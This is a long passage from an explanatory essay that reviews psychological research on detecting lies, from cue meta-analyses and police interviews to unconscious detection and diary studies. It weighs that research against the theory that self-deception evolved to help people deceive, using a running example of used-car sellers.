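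The combined cues correlated .52 with lying. Part of that correlation is luck, because the researchers fitted each equation to statements they already knew to be true or false, so it also fitted chance patterns in those statements. Hartwig and Bond corrected for this with a standard formula and estimated a correlation of .42 for new statements, or about 68% accuracy. The earlier figure of .36, which already included a similar correction, corresponds to about 65% accuracy.

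If buyers could tell lies from truths with 68% accuracy, and their errors fell equally on both, 68 in a hundred would doubt Alice and 32 would doubt the honest Carla. That is a difference of 36 buyers, compared with eight for ordinary judges. Buyers this accurate would give Alice a real reason to believe her own story.

The result was also very stable. Equations did about as well with highly motivated liars (.55) as with unmotivated ones (.54), and strong emotion in the speaker made little difference. This seems to conflict with *Cues to deception*, which found more pronounced cues when people were motivated to succeed. Both findings can be right if motivation strengthens some individual cues without adding much to what all the cues reveal together. Hartwig and Bond suggested that it might add little because an honest suspect in a police interview wants to be believed as much as a guilty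 one does.

Levine accepted that cues work well within single studies, but denied that anyone could use them elsewhere. He pointed out that the strongest cue in each study correlated with lying at .43 on average (a d of about 0.95). No cue comes near that strength when researchers average it over many studies, which would happen if a different cue stood out each time.

The history of the field fits this explanation. In a 1981 meta-analysis, the difference between lies and truths had an effect size (d) of 2.26 for vocal pitch and 1.49 for pupil dilation. By 2003 these had shrunk to 0.21 and 0.39. In general, the more often researchers had studied a cue, the weaker it looked, whereas more data normally make a real but modest effect easier to establish.

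The relationship between a cue and lying can even reverse. When Levine and colleagues first tried to train people with four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, the trained group did worse than people with no training. The researchers then coded the recordings and found that three of the four cues were significantly related to lying, but in the opposite direction from earlier research. The recordings had only two speakers, who each told four truths and four lies. The speakers differed from each other far more (by a d of up to 2.72) than their lies differed from their truths (0.35 at most).

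This experiment also suggests that cues differ from one liar to another, as Trivers's fourth kind requires. However, the same speaker's behaviour often varied more from one truth to the next than between truths and lies. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, similarly argue that even the valid cues are almost useless because people vary greatly in how they behave while telling the truth. To learn a particular person's habits, a listener would need to hear many statements and find out afterwards which were lies. The experiment had only two speakers, too few to show whether a spouse or close colleague could do this.

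Levine's objection considerably weakens the 68% estimate. Hartwig and Bond's correction allows for chance variation in the sample, so it estimates how well an equation would do on more statements of the same sort. It cannot allow for cues whose meaning changes with the speaker or the situation. To test for such changes, researchers have to fit an equation to one set of lies and try it on another. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke did this with public appeals made by people, some of whom were murderers. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that a combination of raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative language had predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy, but failed when she applied it to new cases.

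Published results may also exaggerate how strong the cues are. *Lessons From Pinocchio* used simulations to show how this can happen. In a small study, a weak cue usually reaches statistical significance only if chance makes it look strong, and journals prefer significant results. The published estimates are then too high, especially for cues that few studies have tested. Hartwig and Bond found no difference between published and unpublished studies in their 2014 analysis, so selective publication probably does not explain the .52. But researchers also fit equations to known lies in unpublished studies, so this comparison does not answer Levine's objection.

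### What self-deception could hide

The evidence suggests that people detect lies poorly mainly because the cues are weak. Judges already choose their cues fairly well, and training them to choose better hardly helps. An equation outperforms them, but only after it has been fitted to statements already known to be lies or truths, and it may fail with the next group of liars. Natural selection could not easily produce people who are good at detecting strangers' lies, because someone who inherited a tendency to distrust one sign would meet many liars who did not show it. Interviewers can strengthen some cues by how they ask questions, but a seller lying to an ordinary buyer has few signs of deceit to suppress.

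Self-deception might not remove the cues that do exist. Lies contain fewer details than truthful accounts, and Ben, the self-deceiver, also has few details to give. Believing that the gearbox is fine may calm his voice, but he avoided the mechanic, so he cannot describe an inspection. Carla can, because her car was serviced.

Believing in the car might also help Ben by making him sound more confident. Sounding uncertain was correlated much more strongly with being suspected of lying (r = .43) than with actually lying (r = .14). Seeming competent made speakers much more believable, but in the few studies that checked, it had almost no relation to whether they were telling the truth (r = −.02). Buyers may therefore trust a confident Ben more than they trust Alice, and perhaps more than they trust an honest seller who hesitates. He would have this advantage even if no buyer could detect a lie.

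## Whether laboratory studies understate lie detection

Von Hippel and Trivers argued in their 2011 article that the 54% average understates how well people detect lies. In their view, the usual experiments favour the liar. The lies are trivial, so the speaker has little to be nervous about. The judge cannot ask questions and has never met the speaker. The two will not meet again either, so the judge cannot compare one story with the next.

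Vrij found these reasons unconvincing. The psychologist David Dunning, in his commentary *Get Thee to a Laboratory* (2011), also thought many psychological findings went against the theory, and urged von Hippel and Trivers to test it in experiments instead of arguing for it indirectly. Von Hippel and Trivers defended their position in a reply to the commentaries.

Higher detection rates under one of these conditions would support the theory only if the improvement came from cues that disappear when the speaker believes the falsehood. If questioning exposed Alice, the conscious liar, and Ben, the self-deceiver, equally often, it would be riskier to mislead buyers, but nobody would gain by deceiving themselves first.

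### Serious lies

A student who lies to please an experimenter has little to lose. Barrett (2006) pointed out in *Just how good are police officers at detecting liars?* that most evidence about cues to lying comes from Western students in low-stakes situations, and that researchers have usually tested police officers on video clips of such students. Barrett thought researchers should wait for more realistic studies before telling officers that they cannot detect lies.

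The best-known evidence for this objection comes from Vrij, Samantha Mann and colleagues. They took clips from real police interviews in which they knew who had lied, and had experienced officers judge four sets of them on four occasions. Barrett reports that the officers were right 72% of the time, recognising 73% of the lies and 70% of the truths. The officers believed they had done no better than chance.

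If car buyers judged this well, 73 in 100 would doubt Alice and 30 would doubt Carla, who believes her gearbox is fine. The detection gap would be 43 buyers, compared with eight in the 2006 meta-analysis, and d′ would be about 1.1 instead of 0.2.

However, 72% is probably too high for serious lies in general. In an earlier study, the same group showed 99 officers 54 truths and lies from police interviews, and the officers were right 65% of the time. Researchers can also use only cases in which other evidence has established the truth, and suspects exposed by that evidence may be worse liars than those who got away with it. And since some people are much easier to read than others, researchers cannot tell from one set of suspects whether the stakes gave them away. Palo Alto University's *Interview Style and Deception Detection* reports that Vrij found an average accuracy of 55.9% in a review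 of 28 studies of professional lie catchers, mainly police officers. Accuracy in those studies ranged from 40% to 73%, so the 72% result is close to the top.

In *Police lie detection accuracy*, O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues compared 31 groups of police officers in eight countries. They counted a lie as high-stakes if it mattered personally to the liar or could bring a substantial reward or punishment. Officers who judged high-stakes lies were significantly more accurate than those who judged low-stakes ones. But the two sets of officers watched different recordings, so differences other than the stakes may have contributed.

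Studies that deliberately varied motivation found much smaller effects. Bond and DePaulo found that motivating speakers made their lies only slightly easier to detect, and Hartwig and Bond's equations separated lies from truths about equally well whether or not the liars were motivated. Von Hippel and Trivers could reasonably answer that a small incentive in an experiment is very different from the threat of prison. The meta-analyses are therefore evidence against a steady rise in detection as stakes increase, but they don't rule out a rise when stakes are extremely high.

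Some of the most serious lies on record are televised appeals for missing relatives by people who had killed them. ten Brinke and Porter, in *Cry Me a River*, compared the speech, body language and facial expressions of people making deceptive and sincere appeals. In 2025 ten Brinke and colleagues published a registered replication, in which researchers commit to their methods before seeing the results. FORRT's *Cry me a river* entry, part of an atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed because only some of the cues appeared again in the new sample. So even with this much at stake, a listener could not rely on a fixed list of signs.

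High stakes also make sincere people anxious, so if stakes exposed liars only through anxiety, self-deception would offer little protection. The officers in Vrij's study believed 70% of the truthful statements, so they must have noticed something besides fear of being disbelieved. They might have noticed signs of conscious lying, or that some of the stories were implausible.

### Questions, evidence and mental load

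Conversation alone does not seem to improve lie detection, even though it lets a listener press for detail, return to a weak point or raise something the liar has not prepared for. In Bond and DePaulo's comparisons, people who talked with the speaker did about as well as onlookers. Questioners do better when they have a method.

The largest improvement comes from *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), an experiment by Maria Hartwig and colleagues. Each of 82 police trainees interviewed one mock suspect, who was either guilty or innocent of a staged theft, and then judged whether the suspect was lying. All the trainees had evidence about the case. Of the 41 who questioned the suspect in their own style, 23 (56.1%) judged correctly, compared with 35 of the 41 (85.4%) who had learned to use the evidence strategically. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

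The method depends on when the interviewer reveals the evidence. A guilty suspect who learns of it at the start can invent a story that fits. A trained interviewer withholds it, asks for a full account and asks questions that relate to the evidence without revealing it. Innocent suspects tend to mention the incriminating facts, since they have no reason to hide them, whereas guilty suspects tend to avoid or deny them. In the experiment, liars questioned by trained interviewers contradicted the evidence more than the other liars did.

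A car buyer could do the same. Suppose the buyer has learned from a local garage that the seller booked a gearbox inspection and then cancelled it. Without mentioning this, the buyer asks whether the seller has ever had concerns about the gearbox. Alice says no, and the buyer catches her. Ben also says no, because he now remembers the car as trouble-free, but his answer contradicts the garage's records just as hers does. He may look more sincere when confronted and so face a milder response, but his belief has not kept the buyer from finding out about the gearbox.

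This is fact-based detection, carried out through conversation. Many of the higher accuracy figures in recent research come from similar methods. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, counted more than two dozen experiments since 2006 that reported much better detection using approaches other than cues and demeanour. He argued that the 54% average applies when judges have only the speaker's behaviour to go on, without evidence, motives or useful context. Von Hippel and Trivers are therefore right that the standard experiment leaves out something important, but much of what it leaves out would also expose a self-deceiver.

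Evidence can also mislead an interviewer who handles it badly. Palo Alto University describes a study in which interviewers were more likely to believe guilty people's denials when the interview focused on evidence, and tended to believe innocent people's denials when it focused on building a relationship.

Other techniques make lying harder, and they come closer to providing the evidence the theory requires. In a 2008 experiment, Vrij and colleagues had mock suspects tell their stories in reverse order. Someone who lived through an event can go back over it from memory, whereas a liar has to rebuild an invented sequence while keeping it consistent. Police officers recognised 60% of the lies in reverse-order interviews and 42% of those in ordinary ones. In a 2010 experiment, the researchers told some mock suspects to keep looking the interviewer in the eye, which takes concentration. The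 extra demand brought out other signs of lying, and observers became better at telling lies from truths, although eye contact itself is not a useful sign.

Researchers disagree about how much these techniques help. Levine and colleagues argued that some of the advantage in such studies comes from unusually poor results in the comparison groups. In the reverse-order experiment, for example, the comparison group's 42% is lower than the 47% of lies that judges recognise on average. *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, the reply from Vrij's side, said that this criticism depends entirely on the choice of benchmark and that the critics had reached the same conclusion as the researchers they criticised. Both sides think methods based on mental effort bring a modest improvement.

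A self-deceiver might do better than a liar under this sort of questioning. Ben does not have to hold back the truth while he talks, so looking the buyer in the eye should take him less effort than it takes Alice. These experiments are evidence that a skilled questioner can bring out cues that sincere belief might remove. But few people outside a police interview ask anyone to tell a story backwards, and our ancestors seem unlikely to have done so often enough to affect selection.

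Ordinary questions may sometimes be enough to expose a lie. In a study of a television game show, Michèle Belot and colleagues asked viewers to predict whether contestants would cooperate with or betray each other for a large prize. Viewers could not tell true promises from false ones when contestants had volunteered them, but could somewhat when the host had asked for the promise. Speakers choose whether to volunteer a promise and may practise it first, whereas a direct question forces a poor liar to answer.

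### A game with money at stake

Belot and van de Ven (2016), in *How private is private information?*, addressed several of the objections in one experiment. They paired 310 students as buyers and sellers, who met face to face. Each seller privately drew a red or black card, then recommended that the buyer choose red or black. The seller would earn €20 if the buyer chose red, whatever the card, and the buyer would earn €20 for choosing the card's colour. Everyone knew these rules, and one randomly selected round counted for payment.

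In many experiments, researchers tell people to lie, including people who normally avoid lying because they are bad at it. In this experiment, the sellers chose whether to lie about the color of their card. Those with a red card almost always said so, while those with a black card admitted it only about 11% of the time and otherwise claimed it was red.

Belot and van de Ven found that when sellers recommended red, buyers took the advice 62% of the time if it was true and 50% of the time if it was a lie. This detection gap of 12 percentage points compares with eight in the meta-analysis. With equal numbers of lies and truths, buyers would be right 56% of the time, only two points above the usual 54%, even with real money, personal contact and freely chosen lies.

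A gap of this size can still matter to the seller. Honest sellers with a red card could expect to earn 24% more than sellers who lied about a black one. So a buyer who does little better than guess each time can cost liars a fair amount of money over many sales, assuming liars lose the sale and face no other penalty.

Belot and van de Ven also tested the effect of questioning directly. In half of the rounds sellers had ten seconds to make their recommendation, and in the other half buyers could then question them for 90 seconds. The product was just a card for some pairs and a holiday package for others, with pictures and a description that gave them more to talk about.

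| Product | Detection gap without questions | Detection gap with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain card | 10 points | 9 points |
| Holiday package | 14 points | 14 points |

Questions made no visible difference. The sellers of holiday packages seemed slightly easier to read, but that difference was not statistically significant either. Belot and van de Ven warned that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect of questioning. A simpler explanation is that the buyers could listen for hesitation or inconsistency but had no independent information about the card to check the answers against.

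One result is more favourable to von Hippel and Trivers. The detection gap was 19 points among the quarter of choices that buyers felt surest about. Buyers in the game had to choose a colour even when they had no idea, but a real buyer can walk away when unsure and might act only on strong impressions. If so, the average over all judgments understates how risky lying is.

Other research gives little support to the idea that people know when they have spotted a lie. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* (Curci, Lanciano and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which confidence and accuracy correlated at only 0.04. In the paper's own experiment, 50 Italian volunteers watched interviews with strangers. More confident judges were more accurate about people telling the truth but less accurate about liars, as one would expect if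 people mostly feel confident when they believe someone. The 19-point gap needs to be replicated before it can be used as evidence for the theory.

### Friends, partners and repeated contact

The watchful listener in Trivers's account may know the speaker. For most of human history, people probably spent their lives among relatives and neighbours who knew how they normally talked. Bond and DePaulo excluded judges who knew the speakers, so their average does not measure how well such listeners detect lies.

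Studies have not found that friends or partners are clearly better than strangers at detecting each other's lies. This may be because closeness makes people trusting. The communication researchers Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed in 1986 that as a relationship deepens, partners become more confident that they can read each other and more inclined to presume honesty, so they miss more lies.

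Von Hippel and Trivers replied that closeness may increase both trust and the ability to discriminate. This is a reasonable answer, because each effect can mask the other. Strangers judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. Suppose a close friend, who is slower to suspect anyone, judges 35% of lies and 16% of truths to be lies. The friend misses more lies than a stranger does, so counting only the lies caught would suggest that friendship makes people worse judges. But the friend's d′ is about 0.6, three times the stranger's, and the gap between the two rates is 19 percentage points for the friend, compared with eight for the stranger.

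The reply shows that such a pattern could exist, not that it does. Belot and van de Ven have some relevant data, because a few of their buyers happened to know the seller. Friends or acquaintances were 18 percentage points more likely than strangers to believe a seller who was telling the truth, and about ten points more likely to believe one who was lying. Both trust and the detection gap were therefore higher among friends, as the reply predicts. But the ten-point figure was not statistically significant, and the gap may not really have widened. The effect also came from only one of the four versions of the game. The experiment does show that friends believed honest sellers more readily than strangers did, but it found no sign that people are worse at lying to their friends.

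Friends may notice lies without being willing to say so. *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* (ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney, 2016) describes research in which people talked with a friend whom experimenters had secretly told to lie or tell the truth. People felt less comfortable and more suspicious after talking with a friend who had lied, but did no better than chance when asked directly whether the friend was lying.

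Repeated contact might help even without friendship, because a listener can learn a speaker's habits. Judges in the 2006 meta-analysis did slightly better with speakers they had seen before. To learn much more, listeners have to find out which earlier statements were lies. The buyers in the card game received no feedback until the end and did not improve over ten rounds, although they also met a new seller each round.

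In daily life people do sometimes get this feedback. When the gearbox fails, for example, the buyer may think back to how the seller sounded. Someone who meets the same person for years may collect enough such cases to learn how that person lies. This would endanger a conscious liar and give people a reason to believe their own claims. No experiment described here gave judges years of such experience, so such learning remains possible. Repeated contact also helps by giving the facts time to come out, but the facts would expose Ben as well as Alice.

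### Whether people detect lies unconsciously

Another defense of the third premise is that people detect lies well without knowing it. Experiments that ask people to judge whether someone is lying would then fail to measure this ability. Unconscious detection might still harm liars, because a listener who felt vaguely uneasy could avoid them, lend them less or choose another partner.

ten Brinke and colleagues give an evolutionary reason for such an arrangement. Believing a lie can be dangerous, but so can calling someone a liar, especially by mistake. An accuser may lose a friend and gain a reputation for attacking people's characters. They propose that the mind registers lies unconsciously and lets the information into consciousness only when the cost of being deceived exceeds the cost of showing distrust. They call this the tipping point framework.

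Several kinds of evidence seem to fit ten Brinke and colleagues' framework. According to them, people's skin temperature falls when they watch lies, which may be a response to threat. In economic games, people were less interested in dealing again with partners who had lied to them, even though they didn't know about the lies. In another experiment, people who were told that detecting lies was a sign of intelligence, and that they would be rewarded for accuracy, were right 46% of the time, while people who thought the task unimportant were right 60% of the time. But many of the framework's predictions were untested when it was proposed, including that people would detect lies better with a gun pointed at their face.

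*Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney, 2014) reports the central experiment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, participants watched interviews with "suspects" who all denied taking $100 from a bookshelf, though half of them had taken it. When asked directly who was lying, participants did no better than chance.

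Participants then sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into truth or lie. Before each word, a photograph of one of the suspects flashed too briefly for them to notice. They sorted words about lying slightly faster after a liar's face, and words about honesty slightly faster after a truth-teller's. The researchers concluded that people can tell liars from truth-tellers better unconsciously than consciously.

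Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, reanalysed the data and found that this does not follow. On average, participants were 4.4 milliseconds faster when the face matched the word. But each person's response times varied from one word to the next with a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds. Dividing the first number by the second gives the separation between the two sets of responses:

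4.4 / 146.5 = 0.03

This is the same kind of measure as d′, and it is far smaller than the 0.20 for ordinary conscious judgments of lies. If both sets of response times follow bell curves and are equally common, the best single cut-off between them would be right about 50.6% of the time. Franz and von Luxburg got the same figure using each participant's median response time as the cut-off. When they learned the cut-off from half of the data and tested it on the other half, accuracy was 49.3%. Even choosing the cut-off that worked best on each participant's data, which exaggerates accuracy, gave only 54%.

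The difference was statistically significant because a significance test compares averages. Averaging over many trials and participants removed most of the variation, so the estimated difference of 4.4 milliseconds had an uncertainty of only 2.0 milliseconds. With enough data, researchers can establish an average difference of almost any size, but the extra data don't make a single response more informative. The Association for Psychological Science uses body weight as an analogy. Men weigh more than women on average, but someone guessing people's sex from their weight alone would often be wrong. A listener judging one seller would often be wrong for the same reason.

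Franz and von Luxburg did not claim that unconscious lie detection is impossible. Response times vary for many reasons unrelated to lies, so participants could have sensed more about the suspects than their response times showed. But the experiment provides no evidence that they did. Ten Brinke and her colleagues declined an offer to submit a rebuttal and said they hoped methodologists would find better ways to compare conscious and unconscious judgments.

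Levine also argued that the unconscious measures looked good only because the direct judgments in these experiments were unusually poor. The effect sizes for the unconscious measures were 0.32 and 0.27 in the two experiments, both smaller than the 0.40 or so that ordinary direct judgments produce across the literature. Ten Brinke and her colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that recordings differ in difficulty, so the two kinds of judgment should be compared on the same recordings. Their reply is fair as a way to decide which method is better, but it does not show that the unconscious method is accurate.

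Much of the remaining evidence comes from indirect judgments, in which people rate something other than honesty, such as how hard the speaker seems to be thinking. Researchers then treat a high rating as a judgment that the speaker is lying. Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, point out that this method can work without any unconscious knowledge. If liars think harder, anyone who correctly rates mental effort will separate liars from truth-tellers, because the experimenter has chosen a useful cue for them. Street and Vadillo also cite a meta-analysis in which indirect judgments were less accurate than direct ones in roughly 80% of studies.

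A more specific proposal is that people detect lies better after a distraction, because conscious thought can handle only a few cues at a time and weighs them wrongly. In 2013 Marc-André Reinhard and colleagues reported five experiments that supported this. In the first, participants who did a puzzle for three minutes after watching the speakers were more accurate than those who spent the time thinking about who had lied.

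Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, tried to reproduce this result in two experiments with a total of 226 participants. They added a group who judged immediately, to test whether distraction improves judgment or deliberation harms it. In the first experiment, the speakers described one real and one invented holiday. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and distraction made no difference.

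Because these speakers may have given off no useful cues, Moi and Shanks told new speakers in the second experiment to display certain cues, such as shifting posture and pausing more often when they lied. Accuracy rose to 55.8%, but the distracted group still had no advantage. Its d′ was 0.31, the same as for the group who judged immediately, and the group who deliberated had a d′ of 0.21. The data were about five times as likely if distraction had no benefit as if it had one. Levine reports that another team also failed to reproduce the effect in two experiments. He found Reinhard's original results compelling but expected researchers to abandon the hypothesis eventually.

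Small unconscious reactions to lies may still exist. Van 't Veer, Gallucci and colleagues (2015), in *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, studied such reactions in people whose direct judgments were around chance. For Trivers's theory, such a reaction matters only if it changes how people treat liars. The reluctance to deal again with a partner who had lied is the most relevant finding, because it would put the liar at a disadvantage even without an accusation. Researchers would need to measure how much less often people choose liars than honest partners. A reaction as weak as the one in the response times would make almost no difference to a liar's prospects.

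### The condition that survives

Of the four conditions, questioning gives the best reason to expect better detection outside the laboratory, provided the questioner has something to check the answers against. Hartwig's trained interviewers, who had evidence, did well. Asking questions for 90 seconds did not help the buyers in the card game, who had no evidence. Serious stakes may also help, since police have judged real suspects more accurately than they have judged students, but deliberately motivating liars has made so little difference that the stakes may not be the cause. The case for friendship and repeated contact is still mostly conjecture.

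This supports von Hippel and Trivers's claim that the usual experiments understate how often people catch liars, but it supports their explanation of self-deception less. A buyer who compares the seller's answers with the garage's records can find out about Ben's gearbox as easily as Alice's. Ben's sincerity would help him mainly if the buyer wanted to know whether he had meant to deceive.

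## How lies are discovered in everyday life

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to decide at once whether a stranger is lying. They may know the speaker, hear a different account from someone else, or learn the truth weeks later. Psychologists have studied how often lies fail under these conditions, and what exposes them, by asking people to keep diaries of lies and to describe how they discovered particular ones.

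### How often liars think someone has caught them

In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues had 77 students and 70 other adults record their lies and social interactions for a week. The students told about two lies a day and the other adults about one. They lied for their own benefit more often than for someone else's, except in conversations between women, where the two kinds were equally common. The participants reported that other people had discovered 15% to 23% of their lies, and they were unsure whether another 16% to 23% had been discovered.

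Von Hippel and Trivers thought these figures were too low. A liar may well mistake politeness for belief, since a listener who notices a lie often has no reason to mention it. But a nervous liar can also wrongly think that a listener has seen through a story. Even if listeners had discovered every lie the participants were unsure about, more than half of the lies would have succeeded.

The diaries also didn't record how often listeners doubted participants who were telling the truth or were sincerely wrong, which is the comparison most needed to test the theory. A discovery rate of 20% would support Trivers only if listeners had noticed the lying itself. Researchers later found from such diaries that lies to close partners were discovered more often than lies to other people. Partners may know the liar's habits, but they also know facts that can expose a lie, such as where the liar was on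 a given day.

### How people find out

In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they found out. Only about 2% had recognised the lie from the speaker's manner or words alone. Third parties accounted for 38% of the discoveries, physical evidence for 23% and confessions for 14%. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, and the students often learned the truth hours, weeks or months later.

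This is some evidence against the third premise, that people read cues well enough to make lying risky. However, the method probably understates the role of cues. People remember a discovered affair for years but soon forget a feeble excuse for being late, even if they saw through it at once. Park and colleagues also asked how the students had "found out" and when they "knew for sure", which invited them to describe proof. And some liars may have confessed because the listener noticed something odd and kept asking, so a lie could be classed as discovered through confession even though a cue prompted the questions.

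Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, relied less on memory by having students in Salamanca fill in a survey whenever they thought they had detected a lie. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies. They had discovered 61% of these without suspecting anything beforehand. Of the clues that revealed these unsuspected lies, 83% had nothing to do with how the speaker behaved. The most common clue was physical evidence, followed by a conflict with something the student already knew.

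The students had suspected the other 26 lies before confirming them. About a third of the methods they used to check their suspicions involved watching or listening for cues, and about half involved looking for other information. Of the 19 methods they named as most helpful, 14 relied on other information and four on cues. The students detected 43% of the lies within ten minutes, which fits poorly with the picture of slow discovery through evidence. But a listener may detect a lie quickly without relying on the speaker's manner, because they may already know that the claim is false.

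The Salamanca students noticed fewer than three lies each in ten weeks. If other people lied to them about twice a day, the rate at which DePaulo's students told lies, each would have heard about 140 lies and noticed about 2% of them. This estimate is rough because it combines studies from different countries and decades, and because the Salamanca students surely left out many small lies they saw through. But even if they reported only one in five of the lies they noticed, they would have noticed about 10%, a smaller share than the liars in 1996 thought others had discovered. This makes it less likely that the 1996 figures are much too low.

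### Suspecting a lie and proving one

Cues may matter more earlier on, when a listener first suspects a lie. Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, reanalysed two experiments in which some students recalled a lie they had discovered and others recalled one they had suspected. In the first experiment, the speaker's manner or words played a part in at most 5% of the discoveries but at least 43% of the suspicions. In the second, such cues made up 14% of the clues behind discoveries and 38% of those behind suspicions.

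Masip and Sánchez showed that the original data did not support the researchers' conclusion that suspicion comes mainly from behaviour. Students who recalled a suspicion mentioned other information at least as often as behaviour. The contrast between suspecting and discovering still holds. But the students described only times when they believed someone had lied, so the experiments cannot show how often the same fidgeting or hesitation made them suspect an honest person.

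This is probably where the research on everyday lies leaves the most room for Trivers's theory. A buyer who notices Alice's unease may have the gearbox inspected, but one who finds Ben relaxed may not bother. Ben's belief would then protect him indirectly, by making people less likely to look for the facts.

The protection can be no larger than the difference in suspicion. Suppose buyers doubt sellers at the rates in the 2006 meta-analysis, Ben comes across the same way as Carla, and only buyers who doubt a seller arrange an inspection. If every inspection finds the fault, 47 buyers in a hundred will find out about Alice's gearbox and 39 about Ben's. The inspections confirm buyers' doubts but don't widen the gap of eight buyers, which shrinks if some inspections miss the fault.

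Other researchers have mostly confirmed that people discover lies through facts. Masip and Sánchez combined results from students, other adults and police officers in two countries, and estimated that the liar's manner or words contributed to about 16% of discoveries.

One later study had a different result. In *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, Sánchez and Masip (2020) first asked 70 students how they believed lies can be detected. All of them mentioned the speaker's behaviour, and fewer than one in five mentioned facts about the situation, such as physical evidence, witnesses or a confession. The students then described how they had detected lies in the past. Of those who described one particular lie, 73% mentioned such facts, up from 19%, but they still listed more behavioural cues than facts on average (3.1 compared with 1.8).

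Counting clues in this way gives more weight to behaviour, since someone who remembers that a friend blushed, stammered and then confessed has named two cues and one fact. The first question may also have put cues in the students' minds, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier study asked the questions in the same order and found mostly facts. The 2020 result is a reason to treat the 2% figure as a low estimate, though it cannot show whether the cues the students remembered had helped them detect the lies.

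### Why people believe until something makes them doubt

Levine's truth-default theory explains why so many discoveries come as a surprise. In this account, people tell the truth unless it gets in the way of something they want, so most of what people hear is honest. Listeners therefore believe what they are told without considering whether it might be a lie. Believing by default makes conversation efficient and is usually correct, but it lets the occasional liar deceive them.

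A listener stops believing by default when something triggers suspicion. The trigger may be a motive to lie, a warning from a third party, a contradiction, or a conflict with what the listener knows. It may also be behaviour that people associate with lying, whether or not liars behave that way. If the trigger is strong enough, the listener examines the statement, sometimes long after the conversation, and either finds reason to reject it or goes back to believing it. Levine expects accurate detection to come from evidence, knowledge of the situation and confessions, not from the speaker's demeanour.

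The psychologist Chris Street has proposed a rival explanation of the same trust. He argues that people believe others because that is their best guess when they lack better information, and that they stop relying on it when they get good information about the particular statement. In one of his experiments, people relied more on what they knew about the general situation as the clues about individual statements became less reliable. Street regards trust as a sensible estimate rather than the automatic response Levine describes, but both expect most lies to succeed until the listener finds evidence against them.

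Experiments that give listeners some of this information support that expectation. Sánchez and colleagues describe eight experiments in which people who had only the speaker's behaviour to go on were right 57% of the time, while those who also had useful background information were right 75% of the time. In another experiment, people who could only watch the speaker were right 51% of the time. Those who also knew what the speaker stood to gain by lying were right 76% of the time, and those who knew the incentives but could not see the speaker were right 97% of the time. Incentives must have predicted lying almost perfectly in that experiment, which they rarely do elsewhere. But people who knew the incentives did worse when they could also watch the speaker, apparently because the speaker's manner distracted them from better information.

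Knowing a speaker's incentives doesn't help a listener tell liars from self-deceivers. Alice, Ben and the honest Carla all want a good price. A buyer who is suspicious because sellers have a reason to praise their cars will suspect all three, and will have to look at the gearbox to learn more.

### Judging a claim by its odds

Listeners can also doubt a claim because it is unlikely. The three experiments in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* tested how well people do this. In each round, a player and a partner saw the same seven cards, some red and some blue. A computer picked one card at random for each of them, and each reported the colour of their own card. A player who reported blue beat one who reported red, so anyone with a red card had a reason to lie. The partners' reports came from earlier players, whom the player never met and could judge only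 by the cards and the report.

The mix of red and blue cards was a strong clue to whether a report of blue was a lie. Suppose that people with a red card claim it is blue 40% of the time. If only one of the seven cards is blue, 71% of the reports of blue will be lies, compared with about 6% if six are blue.

The researchers knew who had lied in each round, and they used this to fit an equation that combined four clues as accurately as possible. Two clues measured how surprising the report was given the cards, and one of these also accounted for whether the surprise favoured the partner. The other two were whether the player had lied in that round and whether the player had lost. The equation relied almost entirely on the two measures of surprise and separated lies from truths much better than the players did.

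| Experiment | Reports that were lies | Lies the players suspected | Truths the players suspected | Players' d′ | Equation's d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 25% | 44% | 20% | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 21% | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| 3 | about 25% | 36% | 15% | 0.77 | 1.70 |

The d′ values in the last row correspond to accuracy of about 65% for the players and 80% for the equation, if both kinds of error are equally common.

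The researchers attributed the players' poor performance to making too little use of the odds and to judging other people by their own behaviour, since players became more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves. To test the second idea, the researchers raised the stakes from £0.01 to £5 a round in the third experiment. Players then lied more and trusted others less, although their partners lied as often as before.

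The evidence about the odds is stronger than the evidence about the players' own lying. Players who gave more weight to surprising reports were clearly better at detecting lies, but those who judged others by themselves were not noticeably worse. A player's own lying also had only a small effect on suspicion, and in the third experiment it accounted for about 15% of the rise in suspicion. Players may have become suspicious mainly because they assumed that their partners had also been offered £5. Apart from the choice of clues, the equation also had the advantage of applying the same weights in every round, which people seldom manage.

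Players in this game had no cues from their partners' voices, faces or movements, so believing their own lies would not have helped the partners. Someone who sincerely misremembered a red card as blue, or who truthfully reported drawing the only blue card, would have made the same improbable claim as a liar and aroused the same suspicion.

### What fact-based detection favours

Records, such as the garage's record of a cancelled inspection, can disprove a claim however sincerely it is made. Ben may be more likely to be caught than Alice, because he does not know which facts he needs to keep from the buyer. Alice remembers cancelling the inspection, so she will avoid naming the garage, but Ben remembers a trouble-free car and may offer the garage's number to show how well he has looked after it. Where facts expose most falsehoods, selection should favour people who tell the truth or who lie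 with a good idea of what others can check, both of which require knowing the truth.

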